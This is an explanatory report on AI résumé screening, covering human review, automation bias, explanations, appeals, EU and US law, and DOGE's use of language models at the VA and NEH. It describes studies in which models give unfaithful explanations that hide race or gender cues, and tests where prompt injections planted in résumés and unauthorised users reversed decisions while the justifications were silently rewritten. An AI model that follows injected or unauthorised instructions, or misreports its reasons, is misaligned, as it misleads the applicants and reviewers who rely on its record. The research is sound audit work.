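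The team built two models. The first predicted each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and selected the applicants with the highest chances. The second also added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose two applicants both have an estimated chance of 20%, but the company has seen hundreds of people like the first applicant and only three like the second. The model with the bonus ranks the second applicant higher, because that interview would provide more new information. Computer scientists call this an upper confidence bound method, since it ranks people by the upper end of the plausible range for their chance of being hired.

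| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model that uses the best prediction | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model that also explores | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters at picking people the company would hire, but the purely predictive one more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. The model that also explored had a hiring rate about five percentage points lower, but it selected many more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. The predictive model's results should worry employers, because Li and colleagues believe that most commercial hiring algorithms work the same way.

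The models' hiring rates are estimates, because the selective labels problem affects this study too. Many of the people the models chose had never been interviewed, so the team inferred their chances of being hired from similar applicants who had been. This works only if recruiters saw no important sign of quality that was missing from the data. The team could check this because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. The applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so recruiters probably weren't making good use of information missing from the data.

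"Hired" also means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so it doesn't measure how well the person did the job. Among the few employees with performance ratings, higher model scores seemed to go with better ratings, but the evidence is weak. The main version of the exploring model used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, which would be legally risky in the United States. A version without them still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

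Hedden and Raghavan find the case against monoculture most compelling when it concerns exploration. If all employers learn from one shared record, a type of candidate who does badly in the first few trials may never get another, whereas employers that learn separately each have a chance to discover the mistake. Hiring limits this damage because firms can't all employ the same top candidate, so some must try people further down the list. In their simulations, separate systems still learned better than a shared one, unless the shared one started with every employer's information.

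This method needs an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is and a way to update the model with interview results. A general-purpose language model that scores résumés from a prompt has neither unless someone builds the surrounding system, so telling it to "be open to unusual candidates" won't produce the same behaviour. That leaves most employers with the random sample, which requires no statistical model and works with any screener.

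## Designing human review that can change the outcome

A random check of rejected applications finds a screener's faults only after it has turned people away. Someone has to review an application before the rejection takes effect to stop a false one. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Other surveys suggest less review, and many British employers misjudged their own practice. Review helps only if the reviewer overrules the screener when it is wrong and mostly accepts its decisions when it is right, and experiments have found people failing at both.

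### People who copy a biased model

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 American adults, who were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with about equally good work histories. The fifth man's work history was in a different occupation. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

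Participants first chose applicants without any recommendation. They then saw three more scenarios, in random order, in which an AI appeared to recommend some of the applicants. The team had simulated these recommendations to control their bias. One set was balanced, one had a moderate racial bias based on the behaviour of three real models, and one recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

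Anyone who chose three of the four qualified men had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often both White applicants made the shortlist.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
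| Always favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

Without a biased recommendation, participants showed no clear racial preference. With a moderately biased one, the bias in their choices did not differ significantly from the model's. They resisted only when the bias was extreme, and then only a little.

The headline of Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026) overstates the result. The participants were members of the public, few of whom are likely to have been professional recruiters. The 90% figure also applies only to the most extreme bias in high-status jobs, not to all recommendations.

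A more important limitation is that the four qualified applicants were about equally good, so following the recommendation didn't mean passing over a better one. The experiment shows that people follow a model's recommendation when choosing between similar applicants, and that the model's bias then affects who benefits. It doesn't show that they would reject a clearly stronger applicant on a model's recommendation, but a popular vacancy will attract many similarly qualified applicants.

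Distrusting the model only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 percentage points when an extreme bias matched familiar stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it ran against them. They may have recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the other.

The team also tried an implicit association test, a sorting task of about five minutes that measures how quickly people link a racial group with high or low status. Participants who took it before choosing were about 13 points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs, but none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant, so relying on such a test as a safeguard would be unwise.

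### Why a rule requiring a person often fails

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) describes two ways it causes mistakes. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a recruiter doesn't notice that the software lost half of a résumé. They may also follow bad advice despite contrary evidence, as when a recruiter rejects an applicant whose file plainly shows the required licence.

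Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms well, which they mostly cannot do. In London, for instance, police officers overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled pretrial algorithms, but mainly to detain defendants the algorithms had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on White ones with the same risk score.

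Documents on meaningful oversight tend to call for reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that judges and police officers already have the authority to disagree, but that this hasn't made their decisions reliable. Explanations don't necessarily help either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

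Green also objects that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency that has appointed a reviewer may see less need to check whether the algorithm works, and can blame the reviewer when it doesn't. He wants agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval. A private employer has no electorate to approve its screener, but it can produce the same evidence before using one.

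He also mentions contrary evidence from an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. People can therefore oversee an algorithm in some settings, and an employer needs to find out whether its own recruiters can. The data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions (EDPS, 2025) also warns that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful decisions.

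The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on people who do this sort of work. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much money they would return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict the results from personal characteristics. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" model left both characteristics out.

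In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did. The team told those who got advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference, as the professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one. But they didn't follow either much. Even when a model's overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice.

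Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender bias, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model didn't remove bias by nationality, and people's own preferences affected their choices about as much with a model as without one. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a model's advice and still pick up its bias.

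Gaudeul and colleagues call the low take-up algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. It might have occurred because, unlike in the study by Wilson and colleagues, the applicants in each pair differed visibly, the professionals had a financial stake in the result, and they had written down their own priorities before seeing any advice. People probably rely on a recommendation most when they have no strong opinion of their own.

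### When overruling the test makes hiring worse

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) gives employers a reason to be cautious about encouraging recruiters to disagree more often. It covers 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

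The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. The team then used data on 445 managers and about 91,000 hires to examine whether managers who overruled the test did better than those who followed it.

A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. To compare managers with different pools of applicants, the team calculated

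Exception rate = exceptions made ÷ largest number of exceptions possible

Suppose that 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over six greens, which counts as six exceptions. Hiring all four reds and one yellow would produce the most exceptions. Each red would be hired over 15 higher-rated applicants and the yellow over 10, for a total of 4 × 15 + 10 = 70. The manager's exception rate is therefore 6 ÷ 70, or about 9%, compared with an average of 22% in the study.

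Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were at the 90th. Green and yellow applicants whom a manager passed over for a red one but hired in a later month stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The available data on output per hour showed no gain from exceptions, so managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster work.

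This was not an experiment. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants had turned the job down. The result still held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. The managers also didn't supervise the people they hired, and the team warns that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

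The result is compatible with the finding that people copy biased models. Participants in the résumé experiment had almost no basis for choosing between the qualified applicants, so they followed the recommendation. The hiring managers overestimated the value of the impressions they had formed in interviews. Neither group could tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and making such reviewers more deferential or more independent only changes which mistakes they make.

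How much freedom reviewers should have to overrule a screener depends on the evidence that it works. Hoffman and colleagues studied a service-job test that its provider had built by matching earlier applicants' answers to their later performance. Their study therefore doesn't justify stopping recruiters from overruling a language model that nobody has tested.

### Having the model interview and a person decide

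An employer can have a model gather information and leave the decision to a person, instead of having the person check the model's decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this in real hiring with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm with its own voice agent for interviews. The 48 job postings were for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

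The firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned these applicants to a human interviewer, the AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications in the groups without a choice, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). In every group, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

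AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days, measured as shares of all applicants in each group. Starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, so the firm seems to have found more suitable people, who stayed about as often as other hires. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones. But nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

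In a July 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe AI agents as a technology for collecting information and still report the 12% increase in offers. The experiment covers one firm, one kind of job and a short period of employment. The jobs paid between $280 and $435 a month, according to *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring retention in customer service jobs*, so the result may not carry over to senior or specialist roles. Because the applicants had already passed an initial screening, the experiment also can't show how to do that screening.

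An employer could still borrow the idea for résumés. The model would list each requirement and quote the line in the résumé that seems to meet it, without a score or recommendation, and the recruiter would decide. She would have less to copy and specific quotes to check. But models often miss or misreport qualifications, so she also needs the original résumé to catch errors and find anything the list left out.

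### What review costs, and what it can catch

The earlier example had 2,400 applicants, of whom the screener shortlisted 400 and rejected 2,000, including 20 who were qualified. At two minutes each, the main options compare as follows:

| What the recruiter does | Files read | Time | False rejections she could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the list in bulk | 0 | A few seconds | None |
| Reads only the shortlist | 400 | 13 hours | None |
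| Reads a random 300 rejections | 300 | 10 hours | About 3 of 20 |
| Reads every rejection | 2,000 | 67 hours | All 20 |
| Reads every application | 2,400 | 80 hours | All 20 |

The most natural check is for a recruiter to read the shortlist, which she has to do before the interviews anyway. This removes unqualified people who got through, but it can't help anyone the screener rejected. The last two rows show the most she could catch, and she will miss some.

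Eighty hours is two working weeks for one recruiter, or two and a half days for four. If a recruiter's time costs the employer $40 an hour, the total is $3,200, or about $1.33 per applicant. The total is much less than a year's salary for the person hired, but much more than the cost of running the model. An employer with 100 such vacancies a year would need about four full-time staff just to read applications.

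Cutting review to one minute per file would halve its cost. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had slightly less than a minute per résumé, and in 15% of the original 2,300 scenarios they picked the man whose work history was in another occupation, although the AI never recommended him. Some participants may have been careless survey-takers, but a recruiter on her 300th file may not be much more attentive. Shorter sessions, or dividing the files among several recruiters, seem a better use of money than faster reading.

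The recruiter should ideally record her own decision before she sees the model's. None of these experiments directly compared the two orders, but participants who saw no recommendation showed no clear racial preference, and a reviewer can't copy an answer she hasn't seen. If she reads the whole file anyway, hiding the score takes no extra time. The employer can then send only the applications on which she and the model disagree to a second person. If they disagreed on 240 of the 2,400 applications and each took five minutes to settle, that would add 20 hours.

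This design is slower than using no model, so it makes sense only if the employer wants a second opinion on its recruiters. An employer that wants to save time has to leave some applications unread, or let the reviewer see the recommendation and hope that she reads faster without simply agreeing with it.

Hiring experience alone doesn't seem to make someone a good reviewer. It made no detectable difference to how participants in the résumé experiment responded to the recommendations. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) also cites research in which experienced recruiters who doubted AI still tended to accept its inconsistent advice. Knowledge of the job is more promising, because a software engineer may recognise that an unfamiliar project involved the backend work the vacancy requires. Engineers' time is expensive, so recruiters could do the first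 reading and engineers could settle the disagreements.

Reviewers also need to know when they may overrule the model. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on this. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a recruiter who thinks her manager wants a short list quickly may not reopen many rejections, whatever the policy allows. The employer can help by setting no target for how often reviewers agree with the model. It can also require a short written reason whether they agree or disagree, because people will disagree less if only disagreement creates paperwork.

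Recruiters should be free to correct the model's mistakes, for example by advancing an applicant whose licence it overlooked. But waiving the licence requirement for one favoured applicant is unfair to everyone rejected for lacking a licence. Roy and colleagues suggest reserving such exceptions for someone like an HR administrator. In their tests, language models followed about 65% of requests from insiders who had no authority to overrule a decision. Explicit permission rules and a clear separation of the inputs cut this to 1%. If recruiters can type instructions to the screener, the employer should therefore check whose instructions can make it grant exceptions.

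### Telling review from approval

The override rate, the share of the model's decisions that reviewers change, tells an employer more than the names in a log, but it is easy to misread. Here are three reviewers who each examine the same 2,000 rejections, 20 of them false:

| Reviewer | Override rate | False rejections corrected | Correct rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0 |
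| Overrules 40 at random | 2% | 0 or 1 of 20 | About 40 |
| Reads carefully | 2% | 15 of 20 | 25 |

An override rate of zero across thousands of decisions is a warning sign, but a rate of 2% can mean either careful review or guesswork. Setting a minimum rate would probably produce more guesswork. Breaking the rate down by reviewer and applicant group is more useful. If one recruiter reopens 5% of rejections of White applicants and 1% of rejections of equally qualified Black applicants, she is adding a bias that an audit of the model alone would miss.

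Measuring the time spent on each case is a good way to catch the worst reviewers. The tracking system can record whether a recruiter opened the file before deciding, and for how long. A recruiter who had a two-page résumé open for four seconds can't have weighed it. Longer times are weaker evidence of careful review, because the recruiter may have been doing something else while the file was open.

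An employer can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting errors. It writes fake applications whose correct result it knows, gives some of them the wrong recommendation and mixes them with the real ones. For example, it could add 20 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants, all marked as rejected by the screener. Reading all 40 takes 80 minutes, at two minutes each. The share of qualified applicants the reviewer advances shows how well she catches wrong rejections, and the share of unqualified applicants she advances shows how often she overturns correct ones.

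With so few plants, the results are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, so it would be unfair to discipline her over one round. Pooling results across reviewers or vacancies gives a better estimate of whether the process works. The plants should look like ordinary applications, and the employer should tell reviewers that they exist, but not which ones they are. The results also give reviewers feedback, which the professionals in the European experiment said they lacked.

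An employer can measure automation bias directly by showing the same invented applications to two groups of reviewers, marking each one "shortlist" for one group and "reject" for the other. If reviewers advance 75% of the applications marked "shortlist" and 40% of the same ones marked "reject", the label alone has raised the share advanced by 35 percentage points. A difference close to zero would suggest that reviewers are judging the résumés.

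An employer whose reviewers do badly can hide the score from them, allow more time or change who reviews, and then test again. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or adds to it. An employer whose tests show this should treat its rejections as fully automated when deciding what safeguards applicants need.

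## Explaining a rejection and hearing an appeal

Many of the legal safeguards for fully automated decisions only help an applicant who objects. The engineer whose résumé lost half its text in extraction receives a standard email thanking her for her interest. To get the mistake corrected, she would have to find out that software rejected her, that it received only half of her résumé, and that somebody at the company can still change the result.

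### What a rejected applicant needs

Few applicants know whether a person read their application. In a survey of more than 1,000 job seekers by the employment platform Monster, reported by Built In, 77% worried that their résumé was being filtered out before it reached a person. An applicant can't base an appeal on that worry, and even a lawsuit may not settle whether a person read the application. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

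The applicant also needs to see the data, ideally the exact text the model received. An employer can send this easily, and the engineer would notice within seconds that half of her career was missing. She needs the main reasons for the rejection too, so she knows what to respond to. Her correction then has to reach someone who can reverse the result while the job is still open. The GDPR normally gives an employer a month to answer a request for personal data, and by then the employer may have hired someone else.

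A short email could cover all of this:

> Our software compared your application with the job description and rejected it before anyone read it. It found no evidence of experience with SQL or automated testing. We have attached the text it used. If anything is missing or wrong, you can reply by 14 May, and a recruiter who can reverse the decision will read your original application. We will not fill the job until she has read it.

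The recruiter should read the original file, because running the same model on the same garbled text again would probably produce the same rejection.

### Why the model's reasons may not be the causes

The sentence about SQL is the hardest one in that email to get right. The employer could ask the model why it rejected the applicant, but a language model generates an explanation like any other text, by predicting what plausibly comes next. An explanation written after the model has answered "reject" can't have influenced that answer. If the model reasons before answering, the reasoning may influence the answer, but something it never mentions may have influenced both. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

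*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. Models were given multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always (A). They began to favour (A) even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) put hints about the answer into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the problem also occurs in hiring. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decisions when a race or gender cue changed, but never mentioned race or gender.

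Roy and colleagues checked whether a screener's decision, its list of met and unmet requirements, and its written reasons agreed with each other and with the résumé. They compared each model's ordinary answer with its answer after an attempt to override it, either by an unauthorised user or through a sentence planted in the résumé. In 2,191 comparisons, the ordinary decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of these decisions, and all 93 came with a new problem in the justification. Of the 2,098 decisions that didn't change, only eight had a new problem.

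In one example, the model switched from "reject" to "shortlist" and changed its assessment of the requirements from "not met" to "met". In another, it switched to "reject" but then explained why the applicant should be shortlisted. Anyone who reads the record can see the second mistake. The first is worse for a later reviewer because the record is wrong but contains no contradiction to expose it. Roy and colleagues recommend that employers record an exception separately from a finding that the applicant meets the requirement, so that a reviewer can tell which led to the decision.

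The count of eight problems in 2,098 decisions includes only problems that appeared after an attempted override, so it isn't an error rate for explanations in ordinary screening. An explanation can also agree with the résumé without giving the model's actual reason. It might correctly cite an applicant's lack of SQL experience when the model marked her down for her foreign degree. The team says its audit doesn't establish whether an explanation matches the model's internal reasoning.

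### Changing one fact and running the screener again

Testing a reason is more reliable than asking the model for one. To test whether the lack of SQL caused the rejection, the employer can add a line of SQL experience to a copy of the résumé, change nothing else, and run the copy through the same screener. If the copy passes and the original still fails, the missing SQL made the difference, whatever reason the model gave. Each version needs several runs because a model can answer identical requests differently.

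Roy and colleagues' résumés show how much this can reveal. They estimated how many points out of 100 an applicant for hospital operations manager lost for each missing requirement:

| Missing requirement | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational reporting | 5.0 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| Workflow coordination | 6.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Quality and safety processes | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 9.2 |

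Suppose Nemotron-3-Ultra's explanation for a rejection was that the applicant had no experience with quality and safety processes. This could be true, but the gap would have lowered her score by only about 0.3 points. If she took a course to fill it and applied again, she would probably get nearly the same score.

The test has limits. An applicant who lacks both SQL and automated testing may still be rejected when either skill is added but pass when both are, so the employer has to try combinations. If the screener ranks applicants, the result also depends on who else applied. To explain the original decision, the employer must also have kept the prompt, cut-off and model version that the screener used.

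Running each of ten edits 20 times would take 200 requests. At the prices Eightfold paid in its own test, that would cost $0.20 to $4.20 per applicant, or $400 to $8,400 for 2,000 rejections. An employer might reasonably do this only for applicants who ask. A rubric with a coded rule is a cheaper way to get a true reason. For example, the code might reject an applicant because the model marked SQL as absent, and only that mark can be wrong.

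The test could also show that an applicant would have passed without her career break. In that case, the decision to reject her is a more serious problem than the wording of the employer's email.

### What applicants can ask for in the EU

The CJEU came close to recommending this kind of test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why. The court held that the GDPR entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A mathematical formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

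The words "actually applied" matter most for language models, because a model that rejects someone may then write a plausible explanation based on principles it never applied. An employer that forwards this explanation has arguably not given the one the court requires. The case was about credit scoring, though, so nobody knows how strictly courts will treat a screener built on a language model.

A company also can't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret, as SCHUFA did. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

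This right covers decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If a recruiter rejected an applicant after looking at a score, the applicant could ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

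Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the AI Omnibus didn't postpone its chapter. But it seems to cover almost no systems until 2 December 2027, because systems already on the market before that date are exempt. An applicant is therefore better off relying on the GDPR for now.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Federal law in the United States gives rejected applicants no general right to an explanation, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people see and dispute certain reports that companies compile about them. Employers know the Act from background checks. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first send them a copy and give them a chance to respond, so that they can correct a mistake before they lose the job. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), the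 employer must then wait a reasonable time and send a further notice if it goes ahead with the rejection.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026, seeking the same treatment for applicant scores. The Independent's *Job hunters sue popular AI hiring firm* reports that Kistler has almost 20 years of experience in product management but got no interviews when she applied for senior roles at PayPal through Eightfold's platform. Bhaumik received an automatic rejection from Microsoft two days after applying.

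The plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that it gathers data about applicants from sources such as social media and location records, and scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. They also allege that employers discard low scorers before anyone looks at their applications. The plaintiffs argue that these scores are "consumer reports", so applicants should have been able to see and dispute them. They don't have to prove discrimination, or even that their own scores were wrong.

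Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). An opinion piece, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, supports Eightfold's position. It compares Eightfold to a company that sells database software, which doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it.

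The comparison works if Eightfold only processes what the employer and the applicant supply, but much less well if it adds its own information. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", which an applicant might well want to dispute. The plaintiffs also cite guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, suggesting that the law may cover algorithmic scores used in hiring. But guidance doesn't bind a court, and the bureau withdrew a large batch of its guidance documents in May 2025.

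The case is now in federal court in northern California. The last brief on the motion to dismiss was filed on 9 July 2026, and the court cancelled an August hearing because it will decide the motion from the written filings, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*. The court had made no findings at that point, and no report of a ruling had appeared by October.

The suit names only the vendor, but Mondaq points out that employers have their own duties under the Act, which a contract with a vendor can't discharge. If the court decides that scores are consumer reports, those duties will have applied all along, including to applicants employers have already rejected. Damages for a wilful violation are $100 to $1,000, so 2,000 automatic rejections for one vacancy could cost between $200,000 and $2 million. To prepare, an employer should at least keep the scores and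 make sure that its vendor will release them.

A win for Kistler and Bhaumik might not help applicants whose résumés an employer screens by pasting them into a general-purpose model. The Act regulates reports that one company compiles for another, and such an employer produces the score itself.

### How many people appeal

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many rejected job applicants appeal. The closest evidence is from New York City, where the bias audit law produced two complaints in about two years. Health insurance offers a rough comparison. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. These patients knew the insurer had refused to pay, and many faced a bill. A job applicant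 usually has less information, and can apply elsewhere in the time an appeal would take.

In the earlier example, the screener rejected 2,000 applicants, 20 of them by mistake. If 1% of all rejected applicants appealed, whether qualified or not, the employer would get 20 appeals, probably including at most one from the 20 qualified people. Even if qualified applicants were ten times as likely to appeal, only two of them would, and the other 18 would stay rejected however fair and careful the appeal process was. Applicants who are more confident or have more time are also probably more likely to appeal, so appeals may correct mistakes unevenly.

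A clear notice would raise these numbers, and applicants who use AI to write applications can also use it to write appeals. If half of the 2,000 appealed, a recruiter would need 33 hours just to read their files at two minutes each. That is half the time needed to review every rejection beforehand, and the employer would still miss the qualified people who didn't appeal. An appeals process therefore saves time mainly when few people use it, so an employer that relies on one has an incentive to keep its rejection emails vague.

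Even if recruiters check a random sample of rejections, an appeal can reveal mistakes they would miss. A recruiter may not know that a foreign diploma is equivalent to the required degree, but the applicant does and can prove it. When an appeal succeeds, the employer should look for similar cases, just as it should when a random check finds a mistake.

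## Automated decisions outside hiring

Rejected applicants rarely learn what a screener did with their résumés. Much more is known about a few decisions by American government bodies, because lawsuits, leaks and reporters have revealed the prompts, the mistakes and who was supposed to catch them. These cases drew attention because something went wrong or seemed likely to, so they show how automated decisions fail but not how often. In each case, at least one person was involved between the model's output and the result.

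### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the military. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia began reviewing its contracts for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. Lavingia was a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. By his second day he had built a tool that used a language model to read each contract and label it "MUNCHABLE" if the VA could do without it. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the flagged contracts.

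The model received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, which contain little more than a summary. The prompt included an instruction to spare "direct patient care" but no explanation of how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model marked a core part of the VA's own purchasing system as "munchable". It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in public databases, so no model was needed to find them, and sorting the list by value would have revealed the repeated figure.

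The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia passed the list to VA staff and told ProPublica that no contract was terminated "without human review". He also said that staff corrected the values that were wrong, and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output, so the process depended on the reviewers. The VA said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Nobody has reported how long these reviews took, and employees complained that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before the tool existed, one employee had a few hours to defend a contract, and staff had to make their case in 255 characters.

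ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The overlap doesn't prove that the model caused these cancellations, because the VA cancelled about 600 contracts in total and might have chosen these anyway. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

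Lavingia blamed the deadline, because agencies had 30 days to review their contracts and he thought it impossible to go through 90,000 by hand. At ten minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours, or a month's work for about 94 people. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees, so it seems people could have done a quick first reading, although few of them knew much about contracts.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

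The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In April 2025 it terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had run the grant review. The fullest account is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the judge in the resulting lawsuits.

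President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff first rated each grant for its connection to DEI. Fox then used ChatGPT to recheck the grants the staff had marked as unrelated. He gave it each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a reason, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

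ChatGPT answered "yes" for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the writings offered insight into Jewish thought. It also answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and the reason it gave only described the project and added "#DEI". McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred what answer Fox wanted and given it. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone may explain the answers, since almost any study of history or culture relates "at all" to some group of people.

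Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read any of the grant applications. The termination notices went out about three weeks after their first meeting with the agency's leaders. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the final lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. He noticed that some made no sense and asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE staff then sent the notices with McDonald's name at the bottom.

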